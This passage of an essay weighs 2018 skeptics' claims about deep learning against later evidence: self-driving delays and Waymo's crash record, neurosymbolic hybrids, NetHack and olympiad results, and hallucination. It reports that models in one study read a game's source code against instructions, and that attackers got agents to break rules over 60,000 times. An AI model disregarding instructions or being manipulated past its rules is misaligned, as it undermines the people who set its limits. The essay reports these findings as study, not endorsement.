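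Marcus never set out the steps of this argument in one place. He used his idea of the training space to explain why networks "start to break down on cases further out in the periphery". Later in the same paper he warned, without giving a date, that if driverless cars proved unsafe at scale, or never drove themselves fully after so many promises, AI could face "a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". He saw a hint of this in a Wired article about disillusionment with the cars. He also mentioned M, a personal assistant that Facebook launched in 2015 with much publicity and then cut back to simple jobs such as calendar entries.

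Piekniewski was more certain that a winter was coming. In his May 2018 post, which VentureBeat (2018) reprinted, he called self-driving "by far the biggest blow to deep learning fame". He was especially critical of end-to-end driving, an approach promoted by the chip maker Nvidia in which one network turns camera images directly into driving commands. An image contains a huge amount of information, but the commands are only a few numbers, so the network learns very little about each image from the correct commands in its training data. He thought it could easily fit its examples by learning accidental patterns. His remedy was to make the network predict everything the car would see next, an idea close to LeCun's proposal for learning from video.

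### The evidence in 2018

California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the computer. Piekniewski noted that cars with Nvidia's system could not go ten miles without one. This was fair evidence against end-to-end driving as it then stood, but critics pointed out that he had left out Waymo, the Google sister company that was well ahead of everyone else. Disengagements are also a crude measure, because a cautious test driver takes over more often than a bold one.

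In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators reported that the software had spent seconds trying to identify what was in front of it. Piekniewski argued that a car doesn't need to identify an obstacle as a person or a bicycle to avoid hitting it, and that people react to what they see before they identify it. He acknowledged that the report also revealed a failure in the overall system design. Uber had switched off automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, so the death was not purely a failure of deep learning.

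Tesla had promised that one of its cars would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. In February 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Tesla could have done it, but only with special code for that one route. By August the drive was no longer a priority. In October, as Piekniewski recorded in his update that month, Tesla stopped offering its "full self-driving" option, saying that it confused people.

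The update also described problems at the leading companies. Waymo's cars near Phoenix had trouble merging onto freeways and turning left, and someone familiar with the company told reporters that "the edge cases are endless". Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, planned to launch in 2019. Reuters interviewed eight current and former employees of the two companies and nine outside experts, and reported that a large launch that year was highly unlikely. Cruise's cars still had difficulty telling whether objects were moving.

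These delays were consistent with a rough calculation by Andrew Moore, then the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Popular Science quoted him as saying that a launch in the early 2020s would require safety drivers to intervene over 60 percent less often each year, and that progress was nowhere near that fast. The magazine put the actual annual improvement at 20 percent in some years and less than 10 percent in others. A 60 percent annual reduction makes interventions about 16 times rarer in three years, while a 20 percent annual reduction takes about 12 years to do the same.

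### How many miles without a death?

Rare events make a car hard to test as well as hard to train. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−Fn). To be 95 percent confident that the cars are no deadlier than people, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

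n = −ln(0.05) / F = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

In other words, cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. The figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for more demanding questions and for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths:

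| What the cars have to show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20 percent lower than that of human drivers (with an 80 percent chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

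Google's cars drove only about 1.3 million miles on their own between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test driving before selling the cars. They recommended simulations, pilot projects and rules that regulators could revise as they learned more.

The same arithmetic explains why it is hard to collect training data on rare situations. Suppose a situation comes up once in ten million miles. In 1.3 million miles of driving, the chance of meeting it at all is about 12 percent. In 270 million miles, it should come up about 27 times. A small test fleet therefore can't collect the examples it needs, while a large commercial fleet can collect many of them, though there will always be rarer situations it hasn't met.

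### Missed dates and closed companies

The skeptics were right about the delays. Musk said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018, GM aimed for 2019 and Ford for 2021, but all three missed their dates. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, lists 20 such forecasts that executives made by 2017. The dates for 18 of them have passed, and by his count none has come true.

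Several companies closed or gave up their self-driving projects. Uber, rumoured in 2018 to be considering selling its self-driving unit, handed it over to the start-up Aurora in December 2020. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in October 2022. Cruise was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco, but in 2023 one of its cars dragged a person whom another car had just hit. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems. GM suspended the service late that year and disbanded it in December 2024.

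Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. By October it had reported at least seven accidents. Musk said that month that the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but in November he said it would double to about 60. Brooks judged in January 2026 that a Tesla taxi without a steering wheel was years away from realistic deployment. That looks too pessimistic, because Tesla launched its Cybercab in Austin later that year. Federal regulators opened an investigation the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

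### Waymo's growth and its crash record

Waymo is the big exception. It served five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 and promised to add five in 2026. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it was open to the public in 14 cities by 2 September, and by November it was in 15 metropolitan areas. It sold about 50,000 rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week two years later, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (2026). In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in the state regulator's data that its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Empty miles cost money and earn none, so the growth in rides is better evidence that the cars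 work than that the business is viable.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without anyone at the wheel (Waymo 2026). It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 82 percent reduction amounts to 841 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The distance is well over the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock thought were needed to detect a 20 percent difference in injuries, and the reported difference is about four times as large.

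These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can check some of them because Waymo has to report its crashes to federal regulators. The Los Angeles Times found in the federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. In a peer-reviewed paper accepted by Traffic Injury Prevention, Waymo analysed an earlier 56.7 million miles and reported 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

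The gaps in the figures matter more than who collected them. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's safety page compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways. The evidence on deaths is also much weaker than the evidence on injuries. The total of 270 million miles is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths and compares the cars with people on every kind of road. Waymo's miles also come from many successive versions of its software. Far fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths very likely, but the miles driven so far can't prove it.

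### Construction zones, floods and dark traffic lights

Self-driving cars still mishandle some rare situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars after several passed school buses that were letting children on or off. In May 2026 it paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

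Freeway construction zones have been the hardest problem to fix. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) gives the timeline. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 because cars had entered closed construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Five days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere, as Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

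Nobody was hurt in the Burlingame incident, but roadworks are common, and Waymo's first fix didn't work even though the company had more than a dozen earlier incidents to learn from. This is the best evidence for Marcus's mechanism. Networks that are reliable on ordinary streets can still fail where cones and signs change how a familiar road should be driven, and more driving doesn't automatically fix this. The incidents don't show that the cars are more dangerous than people overall, since human drivers also enter construction zones, usually with less publicity. The crash figures and the ban are compatible because a car can be much safer than a person on average and still make mistakes that almost no person would make.

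Companies handle many of the remaining edge cases with remote human help. When a Waymo car can't work out what to do, it sends a request to an operations centre, where someone looks at the camera images. That person gives a high-level instruction, such as where on the road to go, but doesn't steer the car. Companies don't publish how often this happens. Brooks repeats a belief that it is every few miles, but he names no source, so the figure deserves little weight.

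An incident outside Brooks's house in San Francisco is an example of an edge case. A delivery truck was parked on a steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past, apparently without detecting the driver behind the load. Each time, Brooks made it back off by walking straight at it. Eventually it turned and drove back up the hill, and he thought a remote helper had intervened.

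Remote help breaks down when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo, they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests piled up and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo then updated its software to make the cars proceed more decisively. Brooks thought the company had too few people on duty. He also described gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. A taxi driver does all of this at no extra cost, so paying people to help the cars reduces the savings that were supposed to justify driverless taxis.

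### Brooks's dated predictions

Most skeptics of 2018 gave no dates, which makes Brooks unusually useful. He had worked in AI and robotics for four decades when he published a list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. These are his main predictions about driverless taxis:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
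|---|---|---|
| A service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day | 2021 | Cruise and Waymo appeared to have passed this in San Francisco by 2023, but with remote help |
| Such services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities during 2026, with remote help |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 metropolitan areas |
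| A service in one major US city that picks people up and drops them off anywhere within its area | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service resembled this by the end of 2024 |

Brooks's prediction for 2032 is the one that went wrong. He accepted in January 2025 that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", years before his date. He still didn't count it as a miss, arguing that a car that needs human help is not driverless in the sense everybody meant in 2018. He also complained that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house.

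His standard is too strict for judging how far the technology has come, though he is right that the companies promised cars that would need no help and that the changed meaning of "self-driving" makes them look better. A passenger in the back of a car with nobody in the front would call it driverless, and an assistant who answers an occasional question does a very different job from a driver. On the ordinary meaning of the words, he was too pessimistic about what the cars would do and roughly right about how slowly they would spread.

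He expects his date for 50 cities to hold. In January 2026 he estimated that to beat that date, Waymo would have to double its number of cities that year and then multiply it by five in 2027. Waymo more than doubled the number in 2026, but would still have to more than triple it in 2027.

A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" can fail only if the event happens before then, so a forecaster who chose late enough dates could go decades without being wrong. Brooks's dates were nowhere near that late, and they were far closer to what happened than the executives' dates. He says his forecasts overall, which also cover electric cars and space travel, turned out a little too optimistic.

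### Why the money stayed

The argument failed in its step from cars to AI as a whole. Uber, Ford and GM all gave up on major self-driving projects, as the skeptics would have expected, but the withdrawal did not spread beyond the car business. Argo closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GM shut down Cruise during a boom in spending on language models, whose training costs had grown every year while self-driving cars were missing their deadlines. AI investment never fell by anything close to half, the usual test for an AI winter.

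Even in self-driving, some investors stayed. Waymo raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities in 2025. According to Brooks, it was considering a stock market listing that would value it at about $100 billion, with yearly revenue of about $350 million. He thinks that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox now matter in the United States, and that if both fail, self-driving development there will stop for many years. Investment has moved to the companies still making progress, a milder reaction than Marcus feared.

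Piekniewski had argued that AI's weaknesses were "most visible" in self-driving cars, and expected disappointment with them to spread to the rest of AI. But driving is an unusually severe test of a neural network, which must act within a second or so, often with nobody to check it, and can kill someone with a single mistake. A programmer who asks a language model for code can read it, run it and discard it if it is wrong. A method too unreliable for an unsupervised car can therefore still earn a great deal of money in an office. Investors had little reason to judge AI's office uses by its performance in cars, though they might have done so if cars had remained its main product.

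Brooks made the same mistake later, with more hedging. In January 2024, shortly after Cruise had stopped its service, he wrote that another AI winter might be "just around the corner" and advised readers to get their thick coats (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). Almost three years later, it had not arrived. His 2018 list had been more accurate about AI's rise, predicting that the field's next big thing would emerge no earlier than 2023, from an already published paper. Language models fitted both conditions, though he admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the big thing would be.

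## The argument that symbolic components would be necessary

Marcus wanted to fix the faults he found in neural networks by combining them with the explicit symbols and rules that ordinary computer programs use. If he was right that AI needed these combinations, known as neurosymbolic hybrids, companies that only enlarged their networks would get stuck, however much they spent.

### What a symbol does

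A symbol is a code that stands for something, as 01000001 stands for the letter A in most computers. In Nautilus, Marcus used the equation x = y + 2 to explain what programs do with symbols. Here x and y are variables and + is an operation. Binding a variable means giving it a value, so binding y to 12 makes x 14.

The equation works whether y is 13 or a number that nobody has ever written down, because whoever writes such a rule defines it for every number. A network has to estimate the rule from examples, which is why Marcus's networks, trained only on even numbers, answered 14 when given 15. A one-line program that returns its input would get 15 right without any examples.

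Marcus thought that people reason with variables too. He pointed out in 2018 that someone who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can immediately work out which friends have one. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he also cited a 1999 experiment in which he and his colleagues found that seven-month-old babies could recognize a pattern such as "la ta ta" in entirely new syllables.

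One drawback of symbolic programs is that somebody has to supply the rules. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat began writing down common sense in logical form for a system called CYC. The project took thousands of person-years, and Marcus himself judged the results "not compelling". Purely symbolic programs were also poor at recognizing images and speech. In a hybrid, the neural network would learn from data and handle messy input, while the symbolic part would apply rules that hold for any input.

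A spell-checker can learn from millions of users that people who type "teh" usually mean "the", without any spelling rules. But Google also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", though probably no user had made that typo before. Marcus's friend Ernest Davis gave this example to show why a company would want to use rules as well as learning from data.

### Helpful or indispensable?

The claim that hybrids will help is much weaker than the claim that AI can't get far without them. One useful hybrid is enough to prove the first, but the second requires evidence that networks without built-in symbols keep failing.

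In 2020 Marcus conjectured that hybrids of neural networks and symbolic components were a prerequisite for what he called robust intelligence, meaning AI that applies its knowledge across many situations as reliably as an ordinary adult. He added that such a system would also need a large store of causal knowledge, ways of reasoning with it and internal models of the world. Two years later he wrote that hybrid AI "seems the best way forward". In *Not on the Best Path*, a later interview with Leah Hoffmann, he said that combining networks with classical AI "might get us part of the way there". Even in 2020 he did not say that progress would stop without hybrids, only that it would not reach robust intelligence.

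Marcus's opponents thought that building human knowledge into AI systems was a mistake. Hinton told European leaders that investing in symbolic methods was like investing in petrol engines in the age of electric cars. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods using more compute had always won in the end. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, came from closed domains, while common sense has to deal with anything that might happen.

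When Yoshua Bengio debated Marcus in December 2019, he agreed that networks needed to learn slow, deliberate reasoning, and talked about letting them refer to variables by name. But afterwards he bet that variants of deep learning could achieve "symbolic-like computation" by themselves, without the enormous searches that had slowed older symbolic programs. So the two men disagreed mainly about whether engineers would have to build the symbols in.

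Marcus proposed judging the bet by looking inside a network that worked perfectly for parts that act as variables, bindings and operations. Finding them would vindicate both symbols and networks, and finding none would mean the case for symbols had failed. The test is scientifically fair, but it lets Marcus claim success even if nobody had built symbols into the network.

Marcus was right that a system's label doesn't reliably show what it contains. OpenAI's robot hand, which turned a Rubik's Cube, used a conventional algorithm to choose the moves, and the network handled only the physical manipulation of the cube. According to Marcus, the word "neural" appears 13 times in OpenAI's paper, and "symbolic" and "hybrid" never appear.

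In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz classified ways of combining neural networks and symbols into five types, and he later split one of them in two, according to *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022).

| Kautz's label | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols such as words go in and come out, and a network does everything in between | A standard network for text |
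| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic problem solver consults a network | AlphaGo |
| Neuro; Symbolic | A network turns raw input such as a picture into symbols, and a reasoning program works on them | Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner |
| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Symbolic rules guide the training, and the network absorbs them | A network trained on problems that a rule-based program has solved |
| Neuro_Symbolic | Rules become part of the network's structure or of the error it tries to reduce | Logic Tensor Networks |
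| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls on a symbolic reasoner when it needs one | None yet, in Kautz's view |

The top row covers nearly every language model, so calling a system neurosymbolic in this broad sense is not very informative. Kautz saw the most potential in the bottom row, according to *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024). Other researchers have since proposed different schemes, and *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that none is generally accepted yet.

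### The NetHack Challenge

Marcus's favourite recent evidence in 2022 came from a contest in NetHack, a computer game from 1987. The player explores a dungeon of about 50 levels, fights monsters and tries to bring back an amulet. The game builds a new dungeon each time, death is final, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. Marcus thought a network could not succeed by memory alone and would have to understand how the game's objects relate to each other.

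*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which entrants could train a network, write rules by hand or do both. The organizers ran each finalist's program on 4,096 games. Symbolic programs took the top three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category.

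AutoAscend's makers had written a set of strategies and a rule for choosing among them. The program stopped exploring to fight when it saw a monster, and stopped fighting to heal when it was close to death. It ate fresh corpses until it was full, then any rations it was carrying. If it was fainting from hunger, it prayed, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. A network trained from scratch has to learn such behavior by trial and error, and the game gives it few rewards.

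The result is weaker support for Marcus than the score suggests. The best "neural" entry was a hybrid in which hand-written rules chose what to do and a network handled combat. It beat Kakao Brain's purely neural program, whose networks had each trained for ten billion steps, but lost badly to the rule-based AutoAscend. The contest therefore shows that rules beat trial-and-error learning at NetHack in 2021, but gives little evidence that hybrids do better than rules alone.

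AutoAscend was not a strong player either. Its median of 5,300 points was just above a beginner's score, while people who win average almost seven million. No program came close to winning. An earlier symbolic program, BotHack, once won the game, but *LuckyMera* (2023) notes that it relied mostly on a loophole that the game's developers have since closed.

Two years later, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, trained networks to imitate AutoAscend's games. Their best network improved on earlier ones by 127 percent when trained only by imitation and by 25 percent when it also learned from its own play, but they found that scaling alone would not close the gap with AutoAscend.

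Language models did not close the gap either. In *BALROG* (2024), the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57 percent progress towards winning, as estimated from human games. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in three ways. A model could choose every basic command itself, choose from 78 hand-written skills such as "explore" that a program carried out, or mix the two. Mixing them gave average progress of 1.88 percent, almost as much as using skills alone.

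| | Basic commands | Hand-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress, 14 models | 0.69% | 1.98% |
| Average score, 14 models | 84 | 318 |
| Games in which GPT-5 reached the fourth level | 3% | 84% |
| Progress of a small Qwen model after reinforcement learning | 1.94% | 4.36% |

The skills also reduced the cost of a game by 86 percent, because the model had far fewer decisions to make. This is good evidence for the weak claim. The scores were still far below AutoAscend's 5,300, though the two studies used different rules, and the strongest model in the newer study was GPT-5, from August 2025. Nearly five years after the contest, NetHack remains one of the best examples of a task where hand-written rules beat neural networks.

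### Networks that propose and engines that check

The most successful hybrids have been in mathematics. Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry in January 2024. It combines a language model trained on 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs with a symbolic engine that applies the rules of geometry.

Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine first deduces everything it can from the given facts, but this doesn't produce a proof. The language model then suggests an extra point, D, halfway between B and C. The engine can now deduce that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so the angles at B and C must be equal. In harder problems, they repeat these steps many times. The language model can make bad suggestions without making the proof invalid, because only the engine draws conclusions.

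DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It solved 25, while an average gold medallist would solve about 26. Its symbolic engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hints that people had programmed into it. GPT-4 alone solved none.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced that July, handles other branches of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean for AlphaProof to practice on. AlphaProof's network then proposed steps, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. Each finished proof earned the network a reward in reinforcement learning, and this kind of reward is very hard to cheat.

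At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved another. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into formal language beforehand. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

Marcus could fairly point to these systems as proof that hybrids work. A year later, however, DeepMind entered the Olympiad with a version of its Gemini language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, with no formal engine. It solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model that used no tools, though the company had hired former medallists to do the marking.

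This is strong evidence against the strong claim, at least for mathematics at this level. DeepMind replaced its hybrid system with a language model and got a better result in less time, with less human help. The comparison isn't perfect, because the 2025 problems were different and the newer model had benefited from another year of research. DeepMind may also have used formal methods in training it.

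Formal engines remain useful for checking. Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had also solved five of the 2025 problems, with proofs in Lean that nobody had to mark by hand. In January 2026 Aristotle and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together produced a Lean proof that solved a problem from a public list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, about when one product of factorials divides another. Lean could confirm that the proof was valid but not that it answered the right question. Mathematicians had to work out what Erdős had meant, because he had worded the problem loosely.

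A network can find difficult proofs without a symbolic program, but readers have more reason to trust a proof that such a program has checked. Marcus had made this point in Nautilus, listing formal verification among the advantages of symbols. The argument is about reliability, and it would hold even if networks kept improving without help.

### Who supplies the symbols?

Most popular chatbots can now write a short program, run it and use the result. In July 2025 Marcus argued in his newsletter that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated" neurosymbolic AI, because they did better when they could use such tools. Programs consist of operations on variables, so a network that runs one is using the machinery he had recommended. This arrangement also closely resembles the bottom row of Kautz's table, which had no examples in 2020.

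Critics reply that this is very different from what he had asked for. In AutoAscend, people wrote the rules about food and prayer, whereas the system that runs a chatbot's code contains no rules about the problem. The network determines when a program would help, writes it, and often corrects it when it fails. On this view, the network has learned to use symbols as a tool, and this doesn't show that it was missing a part, just as a mathematician's use of a calculator doesn't show that the mathematician's brain was missing one.

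Huang and Xiao (2026) provide some of the best evidence for the critics in *Compiled Agency*. They gave language models a description of a game, a way of playing it and an empty file, and asked them to write a program that would play the game. The finished program had to play without help from the model. One of the games was a dungeon game, much simpler than NetHack, that had never appeared in public.

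Programs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 won 39 percent of their matches on this game, those by its successor Fable 5 won 85 percent, and those by GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent. When the models had to write a program in one go, without trying the game, even the best averaged no more than 27 percent. In about a tenth of the sessions, a model read the game's source code despite instructions discouraging it, but Huang and Xiao found that this gave no measurable advantage.

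Both sides could cite this result as evidence. The program that wins the game is purely symbolic, as in the NetHack Challenge, but a neural network wrote it and worked out the rules by experimenting. People supplied only the programming language and the game.

Marcus also told Hoffmann that AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was neurosymbolic, although it contains no separate symbolic program. He explained in Nautilus that AlphaFold 2 represented three-dimensional structure in carefully constructed ways. Those representations are built-in knowledge, but they are part of a neural network that learns as a whole. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, dropped much of that built-in geometry, covered more kinds of molecules and was often more accurate. Anyone who counts AlphaFold 2 as evidence for hybrids should therefore count AlphaFold 3 as evidence that networks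 can later do without them.

Marcus and his critics are partly answering different questions. He could be right that reliable reasoning needs operations on variables even if they are right that engineers don't have to build them in. Looking inside the networks, as Marcus suggested in 2020, would help answer his question but not theirs, because a network that had developed its own variables would be consistent with both views.

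Researchers could better test whether symbolic components are necessary by giving successive models the same new problems with and without the ability to run code. If the gap in performance stayed wide from one generation to the next, even with unlimited time to write out steps, the symbolic part would be doing something the network can't learn to do. If the gap kept shrinking, the tool would mostly be saving time. The Olympiad results suggest that the gap is shrinking in mathematics, as does GPT-5's near mastery of long multiplication with written steps, though GPT-5 still makes mistakes that a calculator wouldn't.

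It would also help to compare rules written by people with rules written by the model. NetHack would suit this comparison because hand-written skills make such a large difference there. Cupiał and colleagues suggest that future models could detect their repeated failures, write the missing skills and test them in the game. If those skills worked as well as the 78 that people wrote, the critics would have the better explanation. If the hand-written skills stayed ahead as models improved, Marcus would have a good case that people still need to supply some of the knowledge.

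## Limitations named by the skeptics that later models still have

Language models still play NetHack better with the help of hand-written rules, and other weaknesses the skeptics listed also remain. Marcus included "thus far" in his headings, which left room for later systems to do better. Tsimenidis, who reviewed the same concerns two years later, thought the limitations were "neither unimportant nor diminishing over time".

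The table marks a concern as "overcome" if current models do what Marcus thought networks couldn't, "reduced" if they do it much better than earlier models but still fail in ways that matter, and "persisting" if his criticism still applies.

| Concern of 2018 | Mark | Measurement from 2025 or 2026 | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Needs huge numbers of examples | Persisting | Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens | A trained model can use a new word after one definition, but its training takes far more text than anyone ever reads |
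| 2. Transfers badly | Reduced | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 | Models now work out many new games, though the score depends on the harness |
| 3. No natural way to represent nested structure | Overcome | Programs by GPT-6 Astra won 98% of their matches in an unpublished dungeon game | Programs consist of blocks inside blocks, and a model that lost track of them could not write working ones |
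| 4. Struggles to combine sentences | Reduced | Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84% of questions that draw on several documents | The score fell to 33% when researchers added misleading text |
| 5. Opaque | Persisting | Researchers could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's workings for about a quarter of the prompts they tried | Nobody can yet read a large model as a programmer reads code |
| 6. Makes little use of what people already know | Reduced | Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of a set of hard factual questions | Models absorb knowledge from text, but hand-written skills still help |
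| 7. No built-in notion of cause | Reduced | GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum on a set of tasks that includes causal reasoning | Text teaches models about causes, but networks trained on measurements alone still miss them |
| 8. Suits stable worlds | Persisting | New training cut a small model's average score from 35.7 to 21.2 | Models do not keep learning in use, and retraining can damage old skills |
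| 9. Easy to fool | Persisting | 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules succeeded more than 60,000 times | Persistent attackers usually get through |
| 10. Hard to engineer with | Persisting | Claude Opus 4.6 completes 12-hour tasks half the time, but only 70-minute tasks four times in five | Developers cannot guarantee how a model will behave |

The mark for Marcus's third limitation, that deep learning has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, is the most open to argument. Transformers still read text as a sequence of tokens, as he described, but the failure he expected from this design has mostly not occurred. The mark for the seventh, that deep learning cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation, rests partly on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post about a test in which Astra could not write out its steps. The gains were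 clear on tasks that need several steps in a row, including causal reasoning, but these tasks are much better defined than working out what caused a recession or an illness.

A limitation can persist without slowing progress. It may only keep people from using the models for certain jobs, or it may matter little to anyone.

### Confident false statements

Marcus reported in Nautilus that a system OpenAI had built to reduce falsehoods wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain after meditation. Later models rarely produce anything so silly, but they still state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

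The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* consisted of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer costs nothing. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped the easiest questions, gives enough scores to work out roughly what two leading models did with every 100 questions:

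| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |

Fable got more questions right than any other model, but it usually gave a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Fable, but Carbon would be better for someone who can't check. A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model knows much. In September 2026, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1 percent, presumably because it declined almost every question it couldn't answer.

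When the test came out in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026 the best score had risen to 44. The questions are hard, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a model misleads someone with an ordinary request, such as a recipe.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both stages of training. Pretraining fits a network to the patterns in text, and some facts follow no pattern. A model can work out the plural of an unfamiliar word from other plurals, but not a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

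They made the point precise by comparing writing with judging. Suppose that a test mixes true statements and random plausible errors in equal numbers, and the task is to label each one valid or not. Any language model can take this test if one labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. For a pretrained model, they proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

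Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. It is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining makes it small. A model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones will fail about half the test, so nearly every such birthday it writes will be false. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text is a good estimate of the share the model has never seen. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

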